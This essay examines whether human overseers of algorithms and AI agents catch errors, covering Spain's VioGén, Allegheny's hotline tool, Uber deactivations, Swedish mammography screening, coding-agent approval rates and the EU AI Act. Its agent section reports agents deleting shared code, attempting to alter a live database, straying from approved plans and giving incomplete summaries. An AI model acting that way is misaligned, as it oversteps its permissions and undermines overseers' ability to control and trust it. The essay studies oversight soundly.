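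Officers leave the VioGén score unchanged about 95 per cent of the time, a figure that appears in most accounts of the system. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, and AlgorithmWatch both took it from a 2014 study. Officials still gave about the same number a decade later, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star. Eticas at one point writes that 95 per cent of *officers* chose not to alter the score, which confuses the share of officers with the share of scores. The two can differ widely. In Poland, nearly half of the counsellors had overridden the system at least once, though they changed fewer than one profile in a hundred.

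Eticas concludes that the officers were delegating their agency to the system. Judging that conclusion requires knowing how accurate the scores were. *Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* (2019) followed 7,147 new complaints for 320 days. The police recorded further violence in 14.3 per cent of them. The tool had flagged 79 per cent of those cases in advance, but had correctly left only 35 per cent of the others unflagged. Applied to 1,000 women, these rates give the following figures.

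| | Further violence recorded | None recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 113 | 557 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 300 |

Further violence was recorded against 17 per cent of the flagged women and 9 per cent of the unflagged ones. The tool's AUC, which measures how well it distinguishes women who were attacked again from those who were not, was 0.62. If one picks a woman at random from each group, the tool gives the one who was attacked again the higher risk 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The true figure may be somewhat better, because police protection presumably prevented some attacks on women with high scores. Even so, an officer who has spoken to the woman and seen the flat ought to be able to add something to the tool's assessment.

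For years, under the earlier protocol, an officer could raise the risk level but not lower it, as Martinez, Garcia and colleagues note. This rule is sensible if a missed attack is far worse than an unnecessary patrol, and it makes it harder to criticise officers for leaving 95 per cent of the scores unchanged. In the example above, officers who raised 5 per cent of the scores would have raised 50, which could include all of the 30 missed women or none of them. The limit on how many errors officers could have corrected therefore doesn't settle the matter in Spain, as it does in Poland. Settling it would require comparing women whose scores officers raised with women who had the same original scores but whom officers left alone.

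At least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment, The Star reports. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. The scores could still have had some value, because most assessed women may have been placed in those two levels. If 80 per cent were, a woman in them was about a third as likely to be killed as a woman in the higher levels. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* gives some idea of the proportions. A police unit in Málaga deals with about ten reports a day, and VioGén classifies nine or ten women a month as being at extreme risk, or roughly one in thirty. The police had the power to raise the scores of the 55 women, but either did not raise them or did not raise them enough.

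Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the score less when their workload rises, which would match the Polish experience. Eticas could not test this because the ministry gave it no access to the code or the data. It also complains that most studies of VioGén come from people who helped develop it or work for the ministry or the police.

Spain overhauled the system in 2025. Under the new protocol, in effect since 30 June of that year, the officer takes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, based on the available information and her own knowledge and experience. The protocol refers to modifying the result, not only raising it. It also instructs officers to check their entries against several sources, such as witnesses and relatives, and to answer "not known" as rarely as possible. These instructions may prevent more errors than any override, since an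 officer who sees only the risk level would have trouble noticing that a wrong answer had lowered it.

The most instructive change was to the lowest of the five old risk levels, which was called "not appreciated", meaning that the police could detect no risk. Technically, it stood for the risk in the general population. The ministry conceded that the name was a poor fit, since some of these women were later attacked, and the attacks could be serious. The protocol therefore abolished the level and made "low" the bottom one, defined as the risk of an average woman among those who have already been victims. An officer who took the old label literally would have misread the output without misunderstanding the formula, and the ministry could correct this without disclosing anything about how the system weighs its questions. Making the output easier to interpret was therefore useful by itself,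 although new outcome data are needed to tell whether officers now protect women better.

### Staff who corrected faulty scores in Allegheny County

A technical fault in Pennsylvania produced evidence that is not available for Poland and Spain. Since 2016, call workers on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline have used a screening tool when deciding whether the county should investigate an allegation of abuse or neglect. The worker looks at the family's records and sees a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores the default is an investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

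For a time the software miscalculated some of the inputs, so workers saw scores that differed from the ones the model should have produced. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the displayed scores with recalculated ones. The workers had changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them about the fault. An override rate alone cannot establish that workers are selective in this way.

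The workers managed this without being able to follow the model's calculation. They had the call itself and the family's history. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed the workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, and found that they relied on knowledge of the context that the model did not capture, and on their own beliefs about what the tool was good and bad at. Organisational pressure also affected them.

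The workers also reduced a racial disparity. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues estimated that following the tool alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the county's investigation rates for referrals of Black and white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 per cent. The smaller gap does not prove that each decision was better, since nobody knows what would have happened to many of the children under a different decision. The result contrasts with the Joint Research Centre's experiment, in which biased advice shifted professionals' choices towards men and Germans.

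The fault was a rather favourable test of human oversight, because a badly wrong score for a family whose file is open on the desk may look absurd, like the apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom. An overseer would see nothing so striking in the results of a formula that is slightly unfair to everyone in a group, as in Poland. The Allegheny workers' success also depended on having independent information and enough time to use it, whereas the Polish counsellor had 20 seconds per question.

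### When human involvement is only symbolic

The GDPR restricts only "solely" automated decisions, so it matters legally whether an overseer like the Polish counsellor counts as a human decision-maker. A company may be tempted to put someone in front of the screen and call the decision human. European data protection authorities anticipated this. According to the summary of their guidelines in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024), human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should also consider information besides the system's output.

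On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had failed to show that its employees played much more than a symbolic part in deactivating several drivers' accounts. Uber's software had flagged the drivers for suspected fraud, and losing their accounts cut them off from their work. When the drivers asked for information about the automated decisions, Uber replied that there were none, because employees in its risk team had examined each case. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had said too little about what the employees did and how qualified they were. There was also no evidence that anyone had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts.

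The court looked at what the reviewers could do and what they knew, rather than how often the risk team disagreed with the software. This seems the better approach, because an override rate reveals so little, and it largely matches the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. An employee who sees only the system's fraud signals has no independent way to find out that a driver had a good explanation, but calling the driver would have let her check.

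The Uber drivers kept the GDPR right to information about the logic of the decisions because the human review was a formality. They might have lost that right if the oversight had been real. The drivers knew that their accounts had stopped working, but Levitina points out that a company that considers its decisions human may never tell people that an automated system was involved, so they won't know there is anything to challenge.

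*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), advises organisations to presume that a system is deciding when operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and to apply effective oversight accordingly. The EDPS also explains that operators with formal authority to override a system may not use it because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right, or feel unqualified to challenge it. Its example of missing authority is the algorithm that England's exams regulator used to standardise grades in 2020, when about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

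### Mammograms in Sweden

A large Swedish trial shows that people and AI can do better together when someone plans the division of work. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one supported by AI. In the second group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists. A radiologist still decided whether to call a woman back.

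Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *The Lancet*. They counted the cancers that screening found and the "interval" cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening was due.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

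False alarms were no more common with AI, and an earlier analysis found that radiologists had 44 per cent fewer readings to do. This result is better than one would expect from most laboratory experiments on advice, and it comes from real screening, where about one woman in 150 has a detectable cancer.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11, or 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, so finding them early may have helped. Some might never have caused any trouble. The share of cancers found at screening rises in all of these cases, so the increase needs careful interpretation. It will take longer to establish whether fewer women die.

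The benefit did not depend on the radiologists knowing how the model worked. The score was used to decide how many people looked at an image, and for that it only had to be higher, on average, for women with cancer. A mark on the image showed a radiologist where to look, and she could then judge the tissue with her own training. Like the people in the maze experiment, she was checking a claim against evidence in front of her. She also did not have to work out when the AI was reliable enough to do without a second reader, because the trial's designers had settled that in advance and then measured the results.

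That is an argument for output interpretability and testing, along the lines London proposed, more than for the overseer's power to override. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so its results can't show how much the radiologists improved on the AI or how often they accepted its mistakes. If the AI gave a low score to an image with a cancer, only one person had the chance to spot the cancer. The fall in interval cancers suggests that this happened too rarely to outweigh the benefits.

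A bank could copy the arrangement by sending applications with doubtful scores to two loan officers and the rest to one. It would have more trouble measuring the results in the same way, because wrongful refusals don't become apparent within a couple of years, as cancers missed by screening tend to.

### Doctors who become used to the help

An overseer who works with a good system for years may lose some of the skill she needs to catch its errors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen, and their doctors then did some examinations with it and some without.

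The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before it arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The difference of 6.0 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

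It is less certain that the AI caused the fall. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and it had no control group of comparable centres without AI. The patients before and after were different people, and the workload or mix of patients could have changed over the same months. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent unaided a few months earlier. Unless the AI made them worse even while it was running, something else probably lowered the rate for everyone. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive without the highlighting, and they might recover from that quickly.

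The possibility still matters for laws that rely on human oversight. Overseers could have the competence that the AI Act requires when a deployer appoints them and lack it two years later. In the terms used above, *a* would fall while the override rate barely moved, particularly if the system had made few errors to catch. A hospital or bank could detect this loss of competence by having staff decide a random sample of cases without the system's help and comparing the results over time. This would also give the staff some practice.

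## Users who supervise AI agents

The overseers described so far judged one output at a time, such as a score or a diagnosis. The user of an AI agent has much more to judge. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as an AI system that performs sequences of actions across connected tools and data sources to reach a goal, with little human involvement in the intermediate steps. An agent can search files, run programs, send emails and change databases, and it adjusts its plan in response to what happens.

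The user who gives an AI agent a task usually also supervises it, whereas a bank appoints a loan officer to check credit scores. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this user has to pursue her own goal while authorising the agent's actions and foreseeing their consequences. Whenever she stops to examine a step, she delays her own work.

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who adopted agents early. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite surveys in which 31 per cent of developers used agents in 2025 and 59 per cent in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller.

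### One coding task from plan to summary

Suppose the bank's online form sometimes drops the last digit of an applicant's income, and a programmer at the bank asks a coding agent to fix it. She has set the agent to ask for her approval before running a command or changing a file.

The agent searches the bank's code and presents a plan to correct the function that reads the income field, add a test and run all the tests. She can judge whether this is a sensible way to fix the fault. By then the agent has read several files, which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can do without permission. She can't tell from the plan whether it overlooked an important file.

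The agent then asks her permission to run a script that reloads a database with sample applicants. The one-line command is clear, but whether it will overwrite a test copy or the records of real applicants depends on a settings file she hasn't opened. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar incidents inside the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted versions of the code from a shared server, and another tried to alter a live database.

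The agent then edits the code, and she can compare the new lines with the old ones. But she doesn't see which other parts of the program relied on the old lines, or all the effects of what the agent did besides editing. Wu and colleagues note that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a secret, without leaving any trace in the finished code.

Finally, the agent reports that it has fixed the form and that all tests pass. A language model's summary of its own work can leave things out, just as its stated reasons can. She would have to open the tests to find out whether any of them uses an income long enough to trigger the fault.

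She could easily interpret everything on her screen, but to know whether the script was safe, she needed to connect the prompt with a file she never saw. Interpreting each step is therefore not enough to understand the sequence. Knowing how the agent tends to go wrong would also help her choose which steps to inspect, since she can't inspect them all.

### What approval rates measure

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans. The company had earlier reported a 93 per cent approval rate for prompts. It attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop looking closely at what they are approving.

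The 97 per cent covers only the permission prompts that users still received. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

A high approval rate, like a low override rate, doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. The Polish counsellors' low override rate was damning because many of the profiles were probably wrong. Dangerous commands are presumably much rarer, so users who refuse 3 per cent of prompts could be catching all of them. The figure for plans suggests that people don't approve everything automatically, although someone who rejects a plan may just prefer another approach.

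Anthropic tested whether people notice danger by showing 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in one permission prompt partway through each session. The testers worked in a test environment and knew that they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, so most of them were recognisable as dangerous. The testers refused only six commands that the check had let through, so together the testers and the check would have stopped 943.

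The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start.

People may well take more care with their own projects than the testers did with someone else's. But even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still miss more than half of them. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish these figures, because it used them to justify a change to its product. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have by default let the automated check approve actions in the user's place. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but most of its testers did not pay the attention this requires.

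### How developers say they supervise agents

Interviews help explain why users question plans more than prompts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers described setting limits for the agent beforehand, planning with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. In practice they rarely watched it work. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the developers had divided the work into small pieces that the agent finished quickly.

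Several developers treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent would do. One looked at the plan and the result and said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between." But an agent can depart from its plan. Another developer had noticed that after half an hour or an hour, agents began to do things nobody had asked for. The programmer at the bank approved a plan to correct a function and run some tests, and the plan didn't mention reloading a database.

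The developers took other shortcuts when they reviewed finished work, such as skimming it or taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if they agreed, though agreement doesn't help when both make the same mistake. Another released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". One developer, however, read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly what the code did.

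Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. This view seems fair for small tasks that a developer can test separately. It is less reassuring now that some companies leave agents to work overnight, because a plan is a less reliable guide to eight hours of work than to ten minutes.

A larger survey suggests that many people check an agent's output more carefully than its actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other respondents, 67 per cent did so, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Only 20 per cent of all respondents logged or audited what their agents had done.

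Knowing about the dangers of agents didn't seem to make users more careful. Among people who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which mattered because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve actions more freely. The finding raises doubts about whether Article 14's requirement that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias would make them more careful, although knowing about incidents is not quite the same as knowing about one's own bias. The percentages may not hold for developers in general, because respondents reported their own habits and were recruited through social media, referrals and a paid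 survey platform.

Supervision is also tiring. In the same survey, 83 per cent said that agents reduced their workload, yet 63 per cent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written.

### Whether supervision wears down the supervisor

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the work and keeps track of it, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. If agents fix every fault in the bank's form for two years, the programmer will have missed two years of practice when the first fault the agents can't fix appears.

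Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who delegate their work have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives. Their skills and vigilance decline, and they approve more and inspect less. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train new agents on them, those agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further.

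The evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite supports some of these steps better than others. Researchers have often measured over-reliance on single answers. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues recorded developers' shortcuts during one summer, but not whether the same people had once been more careful. In another study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less brain connectivity. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence, but writing an essay is not supervision, and brain connectivity does not measure how well someone catches errors. They also cite developers who complain that supervising agents is stultifying, but that complaint is more about boredom than lost skill. The Polish doctors who found fewer adenomas without AI are a closer parallel, but the cause of that decline is uncertain.

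It is therefore a plausible inference that months of supervising agents make people worse at supervising them. Testing it would require following the same users for a long time and planting errors at intervals. Anthropic's experiment can't provide that test because it measured a decline within one session. A night's sleep may restore attention, but it won't make up for two years of missed practice. Mitchell and colleagues likewise describe the feedback loop through training as a possibility, but they did not observe it.

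In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents were concerned about losing their understanding of the code.

One objection to the argument is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas a user has to authorise an agent's actions while its plan is still unfolding. That makes the task harder, but it doesn't prove that people can't learn it. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up, in which case what a user learns about an agent's weaknesses would soon be out of date.

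Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but say that users who lack practice or expertise, or are tired from a long day of approvals, will struggle to use them, and that no interface can make up for this. This is probably their best reply. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants never opened a source, even though it was one click away.

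Mitchell and colleagues dispute a third view, that oversight will become unnecessary once agents reliably do what people intend. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, that agents serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them, and that the law already requires oversight.

Many of their remedies are for employers. They recommend breaks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors to test whether reviewers are still alert. They also recommend that the person who oversees an output not benefit from its approval. At the bank, a colleague would then have to approve the agent's actions, rather than the programmer who wants the form fixed. This removes the conflict of interest but loses much of the time the agent saves.

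### From approving steps to interrupting

A more hopeful interpretation is that users who stop approving each step have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents, using a privacy-preserving tool. Its figures on how automatic approval varies with users' experience cover interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

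According to The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to stepping in when something needs correcting. If so, the approval rate for permission prompts doesn't measure much of the oversight that experienced users provide.

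The figures fit this account but don't establish it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may just have been adjusting the settings to their taste. People who reach 750 sessions have also chosen to keep using the product, and may have trusted it more from the start. A simple explanation for the rise in interruptions is that users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer correct the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it.

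An interruption rate also doesn't measure whether users interrupt at the right moments. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent cited a misunderstood task or a wrong direction as a reason for intervening, and 34 per cent cited a risky or destructive command. Much of this intervention keeps the work on course, which is useful but may do little to prevent harm. Users can interrupt only if they are watching, and a command that deletes a database may finish before they have read it.

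Still, asking for approval less often and at better moments might help. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of 21 users preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two more only when something risky or unexpected happened. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65 per cent wanted a check-in before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code. A user who gets three such requests a day is more likely to read them than one who gets 50 in an afternoon. Researchers could test Anthropic's account directly by planting a dangerous action in front of experienced users who had switched off their prompts and counting how many interrupted it.

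### How well Article 14 fits

Article 14 doesn't apply to most coding agents. The AI Act has no legal category for agents. Nannini and colleagues place coding agents under its lighter transparency rules and under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, but they class agents that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness as high-risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other materials suggest such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

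Suppose the bank buys an agent for credit decisions. The agent collects an applicant's bank statements, consults a credit register, emails the applicant about a missing payslip and recommends refusing the loan. Article 14 requires that the loan officer can interpret the output, but it is unclear whether the output is only the recommendation or also includes the email and the register search. The officer can't unsend the email, even if she reverses the refusal. If she presses the stop button after the agent has told the applicant about the refusal but before it has recorded the reasons, the bank's records will be incomplete, so the agent will not have stopped in a "safe state".

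Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 of the Act naively assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. The article may be more flexible than they suggest, because it requires oversight measures to fit the system's autonomy and risks. A provider could therefore make the agent wait for the loan officer's approval before any irreversible step. However, the evidence on permission prompts suggests that she might approve those steps without reading them.

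Approval points would also miss harm that builds up over many actions. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines low-priority meetings, and although each refusal looks reasonable, together they cut a student off from supervision. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while a periodic review of overall patterns might come too late to help the student.

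Baum and colleagues propose that the overseer do more of her work before the agent starts, by writing down the rules and values it should respect and the situations in which it must ask her. Afterwards she compares what it did with those instructions and revises them. The developers in the interviews already did something similar, and the approach puts the overseer's effort where Anthropic's users seem most willing to push back.

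They argue that the approach is compatible with Article 14, which requires effective oversight while a system is in use, because they count preparing and inspecting each task as part of that use. Their argument is good for monitoring, since a readable record of actions helps the overseer detect anomalies, but weaker for interpreting outputs. Clear instructions help the loan officer decide whether an action was permitted, but she may still not understand why the agent took it.

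The proposal also depends on agents following their instructions and on people inspecting the record, which few of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey seem to do. Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet the necessary conditions. They say organisations should postpone using agents for high-risk work if advance oversight is necessary and the agents can't support it.

It is also unclear whether the bank would have to organise any of this. Baum and colleagues suggest that writing the instructions could fall under a deployer's duties in Article 26, which include using the system according to the provider's manual. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this general duty extends to complex oversight arrangements. On their reading, even if a provider recommended that the loan officer study complete records of the agent's actions every week, the bank could appoint a competent officer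 without giving her time to do so.

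## Who must show that oversight works

An inspector can check in minutes whether a credit-scoring system has an override button. Finding out whether loan officers use it for the right applicants takes much more evidence, and the AI Act does not clearly require anyone to produce it.

### A duty on the provider, causes at the bank

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) trace part of the problem to how the Act divides responsibility. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and its drafting history hardly explains why the legislators chose this one. The provider controls the manual, the screen and how the score appears on it. But psychologists also link automation bias to workload, training, tiredness, accountability and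 the social environment, and the deployer has more influence over most of these.

Suppose the software company reminds the loan officer on screen every morning that people tend to trust scores too much, and explains why in its manual. The bank then gives her two hundred files a day and pays her a bonus for clearing them. She has less than two and a half minutes for each, so she accepts the score of 41 without comparing the income on the screen with the payslip. The company has arguably met its duty, and the Act does not mention automation bias among the bank's duties.

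Targets of this kind have caused harm. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Robodebt, an Australian system that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management rewarded volume over accuracy.

Laux and Ruschemeier think that deployers have a duty here. They argue that Article 26, which requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and support, should be read together with Article 14. They call this reading plausible, but a court might disagree. They also argue that a provider must do more than print a warning. Article 14 demands effective oversight, so someone has to find out whether the warning works.

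A provider that worries only about automation bias could also warn users too often. If it warned that each score might be wrong, loan officers would override more of the correct ones, which would harm the bank and its applicants.

### Proving that bias occurred

If the applicant's refusal ends up in court, a single accepted score proves very little, because a careful officer might have accepted it too. Laux and Ruschemeier note that psychologists usually need many decisions, and often an experiment, to establish a bias. Re-enacting the bank's review process as an experiment would probably cost too much, so they expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions and the records, such as time stamps showing that an officer approved each file within seconds.

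Those records still don't show whether her decisions were right. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove it either way, and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

When fairness is at stake, people may disagree about what the right answer is. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring, in which a provider promises that its system will select every group at 80 per cent or more of the rate for the most successful group. An employer then invites four out of ten men and three out of ten women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which breaks the provider's rule, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The employer might reasonably see no unfairness, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such thresholds.

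Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the findings. Under such a clause, a paragraph in a manual would hardly be enough today, because physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing every oversight arrangement could be the gold standard, but they doubt that anyone will require it for all high-risk systems, and a checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper.

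The clause would work less well where the research is divided. Reviewers disagree, for instance, about whether making people decide before they see the AI's advice also leads them to reject good advice. A provider could cite whichever study suited its product. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to give more weight to independent researchers, but that helps only if independent researchers have studied the question. They proposed using standards because an amendment to the Act seemed unlikely in 2025. Legislators amended it a year later, but they kept the duty to enable awareness and added no reference to research.

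### Green's case for putting the burden on institutions

Ben Green would demand evidence much earlier. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions based "solely" on automation, as the GDPR does, some emphasise that officials keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that all these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests they cannot.

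If that is right, the policies fail to protect people, and Green thought they also cause harm. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, so the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt tools that should never have been used. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official. Gaube and colleagues share this worry and cite M. C. Elish, who described how front-line operators become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused.

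Two cases illustrate the argument, though both involve companies. According to the EDPS, the providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology relied on doctors to catch its mistakes. The system recommended unsafe or incorrect treatments in a number of cases, and many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The Parliament Magazine reports that the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator had been watching a television show on her phone, but even an attentive person could not have taken over in that time. Investigators also found that Uber's design did not adequately ensure that she supervised the car.

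Green proposed making "institutional oversight" the main safeguard instead of human oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for the decision in question and present empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process and could refuse approval. At present, critics usually have to show that oversight has failed, often years later and without access to the data.

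The evidence is more mixed than Green's premise suggests. The Allegheny call workers noticed faulty scores, and the clinicians reading knee scans made fewer errors with the AI than it would have made alone. But his proposal is still justified if people fail at oversight in some settings and nobody can tell in advance which. The Polish profiling system would have struggled to pass his test, since the ministry never estimated anyone's chances of finding work. The Swedish mammography trial is close to the kind of evidence he wanted. A private bank has no electorate to consult, so a financial supervisor would have to take on the public's role.

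### What the evidence would cost, and what happens if few systems pass

By a rough estimate, a large bank could afford the test. Suppose the bank needs 1,200 loan files with known right answers. Two senior employees each spend half an hour on every file to establish the answer, which takes 1,200 hours in total. Loan officers then review the files at ten minutes each, which takes another 200 hours. At €60 an hour, the test costs €84,000. That is 84 cents per application for a bank that handles 100,000 a year, and €168 for one that handles 500. Small banks would have to share a test, perhaps one that the provider organises. The results may also stop being valid when the model is updated, because a new version may make different mistakes.

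It is harder to decide what should happen when oversight fails. Suppose that out of 1,000 applications, loan officers working alone get 130 wrong, the system alone gets 100 wrong, and officers using the system get 110 wrong. The officers make the system's results worse, so the oversight fails the break-even condition. But if a regulator banned the system for that reason, the bank would go back to 130 errors. A sensible test should therefore also compare the system under human oversight with whatever the institution would do otherwise.

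After a failed test, the bank could change the officers' work, for example by giving them more time or sending them only the files where they know something the system does not. If that did not help, letting the system decide alone might be the most accurate option. But Article 14 requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and an applicant may have reasons unrelated to accuracy for objecting to being judged by a machine.

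Green would presumably accept that some algorithms never come into use in government agencies, which seems right for the Polish system. But a strict burden of proof risks protecting the old procedure, which nobody ever had to test. An agency whose caseworkers decide inconsistently or with prejudice should have to produce figures on their decisions too.

### Other proposals and who carries the burden

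Most other proposals leave the overseer in place and differ in what they demand of the organisations around her.

| Proposal | What it requires | Who does most of the work | If oversight does not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laux and Ruschemeier | Measures that reflect current research | Provider, ideally the deployer too | A possible fine, if experts can prove it |
| Green | Justification, evidence and public approval | The agency that wants the system | The agency may not adopt it |
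| The Parliament Magazine | Randomised trials before approval | Provider | Nobody uses the system in its current form |
| Gaube and colleagues | A written plan of who monitors what | Provider and deployer | No fixed consequence |
| EDPS | Time, training, authority and audits | Mostly the deployer | A search for causes, without scapegoats |
| Faas and colleagues | Interfaces that suit the overseer's work | Interface designer | No fixed consequence |

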